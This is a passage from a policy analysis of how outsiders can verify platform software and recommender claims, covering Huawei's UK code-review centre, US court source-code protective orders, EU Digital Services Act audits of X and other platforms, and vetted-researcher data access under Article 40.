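But the reviewers could not confirm that the source code they read was the code used to build the software in British networks. Huawei supplied four products for a test of "binary equivalence", in which the centre would build each product from source and compare the result with Huawei's version. The two could differ, as long as the centre could explain the differences. By 2018 one product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install it because it depended on software versions that their networks did not have.

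The centre traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, some tools produced a different result each time, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments. The NCSC and the centre decided that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to keep matching products one at a time.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions became more cautious as the reviewers learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* found the risks to national security "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, the Board could give "only limited assurance", and the next year's report repeated that phrase.

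Matching improved in 2020, when Huawei supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code. Huawei also promised to do the same for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from that December. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software in 2020. The board had warned in its 2019 report that a match between source and binary is not evidence that the code is good.

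The 2021 report also shows how a company can delay reviewers without refusing their requests. Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested, though the board was satisfied that this did no harm. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reports that the UK government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from the country's 5G network by 2027. The NCSC had concluded that new US sanctions would make it harder to vouch for some future products.

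A recommender would be harder to review than Huawei's equipment. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years. If TikTok's code changes 1,000 times a day, it would change about 730,000 times between evaluations two years apart.

### How US courts let experts read code

US courts regularly allow one company's opponents to read its source code, mostly in patent disputes. A judge issues a protective order, which sets out who may see the code and how. Many orders start from a template such as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, whose main rules for source code are:

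- The company puts the code on a secure computer in a secure room, with no internet or network connection.
- Reviewers may not copy the code onto any device. They may ask for paper copies of limited portions that they need for court filings or similar work.
- They keep a log of everyone who has inspected the code and lock the paper copies away.
- The other side names its experts in advance, and the company can object to them.
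- People who have seen certain technical secrets may not help draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

Orders also restrict who can serve as an expert. One *Protective Order* excludes anyone expected to become an employee of a party or a party's competitor.

Judges adjust these rules when the parties disagree. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013) summarises a ruling that made reviewers use an encrypted computer supplied by Apple, even for their notes, and banned mobile phones from the room, though Apple promised a landline. Meta was less successful when it asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to limit its opponents to five paper copies of its code. The judge thought the log and locked storage were enough protection, and worried that if the opponents had to ask Meta for more copies, Meta would become involved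 in their work with their experts.

Such limits can make it hard to use what a reviewer finds. In the patent case *VideoShare LLC v. Meta Platforms*, VideoShare's expert found around 600 relevant files but could print only 325 pages, about half a page per file, and resorted to typing out a list of file locations. VideoShare also complained that Meta produced 31 redacted documents from its internal wiki five days after the inspection, when the expert could no longer use them to interpret the code.

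This arrangement protects secrets well because few people see the code, the company controls the machine, and a judge can punish anyone who breaks the order. It suits patent cases, where the dispute is often about whether a program contains a particular mechanism, but is less suited to checking a safety claim. Experts can't see what the live service is doing from a computer with no network connection, and the order stops them from publishing what they read, so other researchers can't check their conclusions.

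### Evidence in the social media harm cases

Families, school districts and US states have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over harm to young people. Many of the cases are before one federal judge in Northern California, and a parallel group is before a state judge in Los Angeles. In the state-court cases, the two sides agreed on a *Stipulated Proposed Protective Order* that covers personal health information as well as trade secrets. Plaintiffs may have to disclose medical records to prove harm to a teenager.

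In such cases, source code can show, for instance, that a recommender rewards time spent watching, but not how much longer a 14-year-old stayed online as a result or whether that made her depressed.

Some of the most relevant evidence has come from the companies' own research. The school districts' brief of November 2025 in *In re* Social Media Adolescent Addiction (2025) describes Project Mercury, a Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say that Meta ended the research and withheld the results. Meta says that it stopped because the method was flawed. The study measured the effect of leaving Facebook, so it can't show how much of the harm, if any, came from the recommender. But it is relevant to both Facebook's effects and what Meta knew, and auditors could not have found it by reading the code.

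The first of the state cases reached a Los Angeles jury in early 2026, and lawyers there questioned Mark Zuckerberg about internal Meta documents.

In their federal case against Meta, the states accuse the company of deceiving the public. After a hearing in April 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that neither side had identified the statements at issue. The judge declined to rule on the statements and ordered the states to list them before trial.

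## Paid annual audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The DSA entitles the firms that audit very large platforms to see far more than an expert reading code in a locked room. At least once a year, each platform must give an outside auditor access to its data, systems, offices and staff. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and in the first two rounds the auditors' published methods were mostly reading documents and asking questions.

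### What Article 37 requires

The audits come from Article 37 of the DSA, whose main paragraphs appear in BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the accountancy firm's audit of X for 2024–25. An audit covers all the platform's duties under the DSA's third chapter, such as handling reports of illegal posts, and any commitments it has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. Several of these duties concern recommenders directly. A platform must:

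- explain in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its recommendations, and why;
- let users switch easily between versions of the feed, where it has more than one;
- offer a version of each recommender that does not profile the user;
- assess the risks its recommenders create for users and society, and reduce them.

Only the last of these comes close to a safety claim. A platform could meet the first three while recommending self-harm videos to teenagers.

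Article 37 also includes rules meant to keep the auditor independent. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. It cannot audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the overall opinion is "positive", the platform has one month to adopt a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken.

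### Access to systems, data and staff

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and how its algorithms work together. It must then, without undue delay, give the auditor access to all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and to its IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises. This also covers its contractors. The access rule does not mention source code, but an auditor who needed code to reach a conclusion would have a strong claim to it.

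The platform may not influence the auditor's methods or samples. Samples must be representative and take account of personalisation and of groups such as minors. The preamble suggests sampling from each of the groups that personalisation creates, or stating and justifying a margin of error. Sampling each group would help auditors detect harms concentrated among a few users.

Auditors have to test a platform's algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts about the information they have received, or decide that a test is necessary. They must always test the platform's internal controls, such as its procedure for reviewing a new feature before launch, and analyse whether the platform complies with each duty, for instance by studying logs. The preamble says that audits of algorithms should include tests, such as reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment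 and scraping the live service. However, a preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties.

The European Commission also considered that a platform might mislead its auditor. Its definition of a "misstatement" includes errors and omissions in the testing environment that the platform provides. An auditor who tests a recommender in that environment therefore still has to establish that it matches the one deployed to users.

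If the auditor has doubts about the evidence, it must change its methods to get better evidence. If it still cannot reach "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence, it must explain why in the report. The rules provide no fourth grade for such cases, and auditors have instead written "no conclusion" or issued a "disclaimer of opinion".

### What the public version leaves out

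Under Article 37, auditors must keep what they learn confidential, even after the audit ends, but this confidentiality must not weaken the audit or regulators' supervision. Regulators therefore receive the full report, while the platform can publish a version without confidential information. The platform has three months after the audit to publish, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

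This protects trade secrets without hiding anything in the report from regulators, but the public can lose the information it needs to judge the audit. In the published version of BDO's report, many sentences state that BDO "inspected the [blank] and ascertained" that X complied. A reader cannot tell whether BDO inspected a policy, a settings file or a screenshot. The Commission's rules require the contract between auditor and platform to be attached to the report, but the published appendix contains only the word "confidential".

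In X's *Independent Audit* of 2024, the consultancy FTI Consulting found that X had not told users which criteria mattered most in its feed, and drafted an explanation for X to publish. The public version includes three criteria for the first, rough stage of ranking, but X withheld those for the main stage, leaving ten empty bullet points.

### How auditors checked the feeds

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares four audits from 2024 by accountancy firms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison is based on the public versions of the audit reports, which may not describe everything the auditors did.

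All four audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts. Under it, auditors question staff, watch them carry out procedures, and inspect documents, settings or samples of code. They may also ask third parties for confirmation or repeat a procedure themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit systems that stay much the same. A company's check on who approves invoices will probably still work next month, but a recommender that retrains on new data may not behave as it did when the auditor looked.

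The table shows how auditors checked one duty, that users can easily choose between versions of a feed. It includes both audits of X.

| Audit | What the auditor reported doing | Did it test the recommender? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY, 2024 | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Yes, by its outputs |
| Facebook and Instagram, EY, 2024 | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | No, only the interface |
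| TikTok, KPMG, 2024 | Tried to establish whether the options had worked throughout the audited period | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the recommender |
| X, FTI, 2024 | Compared internal documents with the options on the site; interviewed staff | No |
| X, BDO, 2025 | Asked staff, read public documentation and checked the "For You" and "Following" tabs | No, only the interface |

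None of these descriptions mentions reading the recommender's code, although Solarova and colleagues list code inspection among the methods of such audits in general. EY's check of YouTube was the closest to an experiment, but EY did not report how much the recommendations had changed. EY checked the same duty for Facebook and Instagram only by looking at the interface.

KPMG asked whether a setting had worked in the months before the audit as well as on the day, a harder question than the other auditors asked, and admitted that it could not answer it. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors acknowledged such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Because the TikTok and Facebook audits measured different things, their grades do not show that TikTok's users had less control than Facebook's.

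The audits of X also show that auditors sometimes make little use of their access. Neither FTI nor BDO reported using internal data to check whether X's non-profiling feed ignores the user's profile. FTI found that the recommender that orders replies under a post had no non-profiling option. X had already noticed the gap and added the option on 9 August 2024, two weeks before the audited period ended. FTI saw it working but had no time to test it.

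Auditors who inspect documents and menus can also miss false information. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the explanations that TikTok attaches to its recommendations. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers found this by comparing the explanations with what their own accounts had done, and an auditor who checked only that TikTok offered explanations would have missed it.

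### X's first auditor

FTI audited X between March and August 2024. Like the other auditors, it relied on documents, written answers and interviews. It had planned more tests for several duties, including two on recommenders, but cut them back because X did not make the necessary experts available. FTI also reported that it had collected less evidence in some areas because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged.

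FTI was more willing than other auditors to count missing evidence against the platform. It asked X for its analysis of how much each ranking criterion mattered, did not receive it, and gave X a negative conclusion on its explanation of its feed. FTI also asked several times for the documents behind X's risk assessment. When X failed to produce them, FTI recorded "no conclusion" on whether X was meeting the DSA's requirement to keep them.

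FTI also gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced risk. X did not clearly explain in its risk assessment how its recommenders affected each risk. In the part on illegal sales, X listed five risks and five controls without saying which control dealt with which risk, and then halved its estimate of the overall risk. FTI found only one measure of whether X's controls worked, a count of the prohibited posts that users reported after X's systems had missed them. FTI also could not confirm that X had changed its algorithms in response to any risk it had identified.

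FTI was not always strict. The DSA bans targeting ads through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as people's religion or health. X has a list of terms that it blocks advertisers from using, but it showed FTI only a small sample because it considered the list legally privileged. FTI could not test the system fully, yet it claimed a "high level of assurance" and gave a positive conclusion.

It is also unclear whether FTI saw the ranking weights. FTI wrote that X's main ranking stage "has no weights assigned to each parameter", although Twitter had published weights for that stage in 2023. FTI may have meant the model's input signals, which have no fixed weights, rather than the reactions it predicts. The published report does not include how much a like or a reply counted on the live service. FTI had a right to that information if the audit required it.

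### The change to BDO

John Albert of the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. X argued that the Commission was already investigating it, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might come to disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the next audit.

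| Duty | FTI, August 2023 to August 2024 | BDO, August 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain which criteria matter most in the feed | Negative: X's pages did not make this clear | Positive: staff and public documentation confirmed it |
| Offer recommenders without profiling | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Protect minors | Negative: X relied on the age users gave | Positive: X removed users under 13 and restricted advertisements to minors |
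| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | No conclusion: X did not produce them | Positive |
| Assess how recommenders affect risks | Negative | Not judged |
| Reduce those risks | Negative | Not judged |

X may have improved some of its practices between the two audits. But BDO's entry on explaining the feed mentions neither FTI's objection nor anything X had done about it. BDO accepted X's protection of minors after reading X's own 2023 risk assessment and checking that X removed underage accounts. Neither step addressed FTI's objection that a child can enter a false age.

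BDO wrote that it had ascertained that X preserved its risk assessment for at least three years. But X completed its first assessment in September 2023, less than two years before the audited period ended, so BDO could only have confirmed that X intended to keep it that long.

BDO also recorded no changes to the audited systems during the period. Yet the code that X published in September 2025 contained the rebuilt For You feed and the Grok layer. If X had deployed any of this by the end of June, BDO missed it.

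The overall opinion was "negative" both times. FTI concluded that X was breaking the law, whereas BDO found no breaches but could not judge ten duties because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. BDO wrote that its opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Its negative opinion seems inconsistent with the Commission's rules, which require at least one negative conclusion for an overall negative opinion.

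BDO examined 75 duties and gave 51 a positive conclusion, with or without comments. It did not judge the ten under investigation. The other 14 had not arisen during the period, so BDO checked only whether X had a procedure ready. These 14 included the duty to explain X's recommender to regulators on request.

Albert suggests that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold its opinion. The order of events fits this but does not establish X's motive. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and some other EU laws require companies to change them because auditors can become too friendly with long-term clients. Whatever X's reasons, every audit firm can see that a platform unhappy with one report can hire another firm for the next.

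### The first two rounds

Nineteen services went through both rounds. In the first, EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Albert reviewed all 19 reports for their conclusions on assessing and reducing risk. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments, and X was the only platform with any negative ones. Auditors declined to give an opinion on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the Commission was investigating. When the second round of reports came out in late November 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. On the same timetable, the third round was due in late November 2026.

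Albert found that auditors had mostly checked platforms' procedures on risk, such as whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure against it. A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed. They would have had to decide how large an impact counts as critical, which neither the law nor the Commission had defined.

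### Whether auditors should wait for the Commission

The practice of withholding opinions follows guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. The group advises auditors that they should often give no conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating it. The firms argue that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen, which could change their conclusion. BDO made the same argument about X, adding that it did not know what criteria the Commission was applying.

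Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows such disclaimers. Albert wrote after the second round that the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

The firms' argument is not very convincing. An auditor can never be sure that it has seen everything a regulator holds, and the rules require a high level of confidence, not certainty. Under the European Commission's rules, outside signs of a problem can also be grounds for reasonable doubt, which obliges an auditor to run tests. An open investigation seems to be such a sign, so it should lead to more testing. FTI showed that an auditor can reach a conclusion during an investigation by judging the evidence it has.

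When auditors withhold an opinion on duties the Commission is investigating, the public also loses the audit where it would be most useful. Investigations can last for years, and a platform's appeals could add several more.

### Vague standards and the platform's own benchmarks

Some of the inconsistency comes from the law. Solarova and colleagues point out that the DSA does not define the "most significant" criteria in a recommender or "plain and intelligible language". It also sets no test for when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor and so must not show them advertisements based on profiling. EY accepted the ages that users had given Meta. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the company's method for separating minors from adults, but it published no error rate.

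The Commission designed the system so that auditors have to start from the platform's own benchmarks, though its rules let them criticise a benchmark through a "positive with comments" conclusion. But a platform with undemanding benchmarks begins with an advantage, and it pays the auditor who might object to them. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. They also accept that very rigid standards could suit some platforms badly and go out of date.

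In its preamble, the Commission partly answers these criticisms by describing the audits as one of several sources of information for regulators. An audit that assesses risk poorly can still catch a missing setting or a late report. However, a positive conclusion is not evidence that a feed is safe.

### Adding tests of the live service

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with sock-puppet accounts, which can run for weeks and use the same measurements on every platform. For example, they describe a test of whether a platform uses profiling to target advertisements at minors. The auditor would set up one group of accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and another with stated ages of 18 to 25, and give both groups the same interests. The accounts would watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor would count the advertisements that matched their interests.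 If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these than the adults' accounts, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

That conclusion would be unsafe because a test with too few accounts can fail to find a real difference, so the auditor might wrongly find that a law-abiding platform had broken the law. The platform may also have chosen to show an advertisement for games beside a gaming video because of the video, without using any profile of the viewer. The auditor could reduce both problems by using more accounts and by comparing each with a new account watching the same video. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that sock-puppet tests are technically demanding, often unrealistic and hard to replicate.

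A DSA auditor can do better by asking for the platform's logs. It could draw a random sample of real accounts registered to minors, count the advertisements they received and check which data the system had used to select each one. It could also test a claim that a change to the feed had halved a rare harm, because the logs would supply the large samples that an outsider struggles to collect. The European Commission's rules already require auditors to compare how a platform addressed its risks before and after it introduced a safety measure. In X's case, FTI could not confirm that X had made any such change to its algorithms, and BDO did not judge whether it had.

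## Approved researchers asking for internal data under EU law

The DSA's paid auditors can use a platform's logs to test claims about its feed, but the first published audits contain little sign that they did. University researchers, whom the platform neither chooses nor pays, can now ask for the same kinds of records. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, a vetted researcher, meaning one approved by a national regulator, can obtain a very large platform's non-public data, but only for research on risks to society in the EU or the platform's measures against them. Applications opened in October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 no regulator had approved an application.

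### Who applies and who decides

Each EU country has a regulator for the DSA, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For most large platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country instead, but it only makes an initial assessment and passes the application on to the coordinator that decides.

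Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, lists the conditions for approval. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the project concerns a risk the DSA covers, that they need the data and the period requested, and that they can keep the data secure and confidential. A civil society group that does scientific research may qualify, but a journalist who is not affiliated with a research organisation cannot.

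Each application covers one project on one platform. A team that wants to compare TikTok with Instagram has to apply twice, and a colleague who joins later needs a new application.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Within 80 working days of receiving an application, the regulator must either send the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data, or tell the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. The reasoned request specifies the start date, end date and conditions of access. The regulator publishes an overview of the request so that later applicants can learn from successful applications.

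The regulator chooses how researchers receive the data. The platform may send them files, or they may have to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which they can't take the underlying records. The environment's operator, which can be the platform or another company, must give each researcher a separate login, keep logs of access and provide enough computing power for the project. Platforms may not ban standard analysis tools or set their own deletion rules if that would hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions.

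### What researchers can ask for

In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission gives examples of data that researchers can request. Several go to the centre of a recommender:

- records of what individual users saw and how they reacted;
- data used to personalise recommendations;
- results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users;
- data about moderation systems, including logs of changes to them.

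The platform must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data. If sharing it would expose a serious weakness in the platform's service, the platform must notify the regulator and, where possible, offer an alternative.

To help researchers decide what to request, platforms must publish catalogues of their data. Researchers can also request data that isn't listed, but a poor catalogue leaves them guessing what the company stores. In a September 2026 lecture, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS found the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

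Neither the DSA's access rule nor the 2025 regulation mentions source code. The best argument that researchers can request it is Coimisiún na Meán's statement that "any type of data may be requested" if the application meets the conditions, but that guidance is not binding. A platform could argue that "data" does not include source code, because the Commission's examples are mostly records of what a system did or descriptions of it, and the DSA deals separately with the Commission's own power to inspect algorithms.

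Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by reading it as aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. That reading would exclude source code, but it seems too narrow because it would also exclude many of the individual records in the Commission's own list. Even on a broad reading, researchers would have to show that they need the code, which would be hard if they were testing a claim about what teenagers saw. A list of the ranking weights used on particular dates is also easier to defend as data than the whole program.

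### When a platform objects

A platform that receives a reasoned request has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it, on one of two grounds. The first is that the platform does not have access to the data, perhaps because the data don't exist or the platform cannot decrypt them. The second is that giving access would create a significant vulnerability in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

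The platform must also propose an alternative under Article 40(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces. This can be another way of providing the same data, or other data that would be appropriate and sufficient for the research. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

When a platform objects on grounds of secrecy or security, the regulator considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce the risk. A platform worried about its ranking weights would therefore have to explain how they might leak from a monitored system that researchers cannot copy files out of. The Commission's preamble states that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal, though they may justify stricter security.

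The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read X's disputed notes itself before deciding what X could withhold. The regulation does not require regulators to inspect the data in this way, though they can ask the platform for more information and consult independent experts.

If the platform disagrees with the decision, it can ask for mediation within five working days. The regulator may decline. If it accepts, the two sides agree on a mediator, and the platform pays. The regulator can invite the researcher but doesn't have to, so it and the platform could agree to narrow a request without the researcher. The mediator cannot impose an outcome, and if the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands.

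The platform can go to court at any stage. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson advises platforms based in Ireland that if they object to giving a researcher any data at all, they may need to bring a separate appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives.

### A request about self-harm videos

Suppose a platform based in Ireland says that a change to its feed cut the share of self-harm videos in its recommendations to users aged 13 to 17 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A team at a Dutch university wants to check this claim.

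With independent draws, the team would need about 47,000 recommendations from each period. But if 1% of the accounts see all the harmful videos, the similarity within each feed (*ρ*) is about 0.1, and taking 100 recommendations per account multiplies that number by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9:

47,000 × 10.9 ≈ 512,000 recommendations, or about 5,100 accounts in each period

The platform could draw this sample from its logs.

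A fall in the rate would not by itself show that the change to the feed caused it, because users might have posted fewer such videos that month. The team therefore also asks for the results of the platform's A/B test of the change. It asks for the ranking weights before and after the change to see what the platform altered. It also asks for the threshold at which the platform's classifier labels a video as self-harm. If the platform had raised that threshold at the same time, the classifier would have labelled fewer videos even if teenagers saw just as many self-harm videos as before.

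In their application, the researchers propose a secure environment and assess the risks to the teenagers' privacy. The regulator approves the application, and the platform asks for amendments. The table shows how the two sides might resolve the requested amendments.

| Data requested | Likely objection | Alternative that still answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Each account's recommendations | The records could identify a teenager | Replace account names with random codes and let only aggregate results leave the secure environment |
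| A/B test results | They reveal how the company develops its feed | Supply the results for this change only, with the size of each group |
| Ranking weights | They are trade secrets | Let the team read them in the secure environment but publish only which weights rose or fell |
| Classifier threshold | People could edit videos to stay just below it | Withhold the number, but supply videos from both sides of the threshold for the team to judge |

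An offer of monthly totals instead of individual records should fail, because the team could not use totals to work out how many accounts saw the harmful videos or to check the labels.

If every step took as long as the rules normally allow, the dispute would last about eight months.

| Step | Time limit | Weeks since the application |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days | 16 |
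| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days | 18 |
| Regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 20 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 21 |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 33 |

Public holidays, extensions or a court case would make the wait longer. By then the platform may have changed its feed again, but researchers could still use the old logs to check whether the original claim was true, if the platform had kept them.

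The team would still depend on the platform to draw the sample honestly. The regulation gives outsiders no procedure for confirming that the platform selected accounts at random or left nothing out. The team could compare the records with feeds that volunteers donate. The Commission's preamble encourages researchers to combine platform data with other sources, but doing so may be difficult inside a secure environment.

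Other scientists would find the study hard to check. Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to anyone outside their approved team, including a journal's reviewers, or to reuse it in another project. A second team would have to apply for its own access.

### The first year of applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to try the procedure. Their 2026 paper, *If at first you don't succeed*, describes how their team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content after the Romanian presidential election of 2024, in which hidden influencer marketing seemed to have amplified some candidates. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface failed to deliver, and for non-public material such as TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules and posts that users had reported.

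Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It found that the team had failed five of seven points, including security and confidentiality, independence from commercial interests, and justification for the data and periods requested. The team's members worked full time at two Dutch universities but had not proved their status as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the procedure, but Irish law did.

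Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like one for a research grant, although it was a legal request that a platform might challenge in court. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer from the start. But they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. The Irish guidance appeared in February 2026, the month of the rejection.

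Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access. Weller told an audience on 16 September that regulators had approved nobody and were going through several rounds of questions with applicants.

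Platforms had delivered no data under Article 40(4) because no application had been approved. They had also had no chance to claim that a request threatened their trade secrets, because they can ask for an amendment only after a regulator has issued a reasoned request. But the Dutch team had already lost partly because of its plans for keeping data confidential.

The regulators have been cautious, which is understandable because a careless approval could expose millions of users' records and would probably end in court. These delays are not evidence that platforms have blocked the procedure. But until a regulator issues a reasoned request, nobody will know how well the amendment rules work.

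### Public data and the fine on X

Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the DSA has given researchers a separate right to data that is publicly accessible on a very large platform. Researchers apply to the platform itself and don't need a university position. This data raises few trade secrecy questions because anyone can already see it, but like scraped posts, it doesn't show whose feeds a post appeared in.

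X resisted even this, and on 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers, and the rest was for X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee posted a partly redacted copy of the decision, which they said they had obtained by subpoena.

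*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analysed that copy. For the first five months after the right took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It could name only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time, and it sometimes left researchers without a reply for more than a month. X steered rejected applicants towards paid access, and it gave approved researchers the equivalent of a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

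The Commission rejected X's main reasons for turning researchers away. Researchers do not have to live in the EU, as long as their work helps people understand risks there. They may study how people misuse a platform as well as how its systems are designed. X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. Marsh and Seiling conclude that eligible researchers can scrape without asking first, though a platform may block them until they show that they qualify.

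X then submitted a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted in July. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. An independent auditor will then check the changes, and X must follow any recommendations.

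The national regulators' joint board had advised that X's plan was insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. The board had good reason to concentrate on the audit, because X's first DSA auditor had trouble getting evidence.

Better screening of applicants will not help much if the data are poor. Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* argues that the plan addresses only half the problem, since researchers also need to know what they will find once they have access. In notes on another talk, Bruns records that X rejected about three quarters of applications for data while TikTok approved about three quarters. Yet Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

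In October 2025 the Commission had reached similar preliminary findings about TikTok and Meta. It thought both companies' procedures and tools for accessing public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can respond before any final decision, so these findings do not establish that either broke the law.

X is contesting the fine while it carries out the plan. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that the EU's General Court registered three cases on 16 February 2026: one from Elon Musk, one from X.AI Holdings, and a joint one from two X companies. X.AI Holdings asks the court to annul the decision (EU General Court, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). Failing that, it asks the court to annul the decision as far as it concerns X.AI Holdings or to cancel all or part of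 the fines.

In September the US government announced that it had applied to join two of the cases on X's side, in support of annulment (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The court has to decide whether to let it join (Crofts, *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*, 2026). If the court annulled the part of the decision about researchers, the Commission would lose its firmest statement so far of what Article 40(12) requires.

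### Britain and the United States

Britain has no working scheme of this kind, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a similar right through regulations that require online services to provide information for research into online safety. In September 2026 an expert taskforce found that researchers still faced significant barriers to social media data, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

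*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, as part of a settlement that still needed a court's approval. The British government expected similar protections for users in the UK. Without better access to data, independent researchers would struggle to establish whether such measures work.

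The United States has no federal law that gives researchers access to platforms' internal data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2022, would have required platforms to supply data to research projects that the National Science Foundation approved, but Congress did not pass it.

*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that both of the DSA's access rights are open to people outside the EU, so American and British researchers can apply. But their research has to concern risks in the EU. A team at an American university could use Article 40(4) to request data on what a platform recommends to teenagers in Dublin, but not for a study only of teenagers in Ohio.

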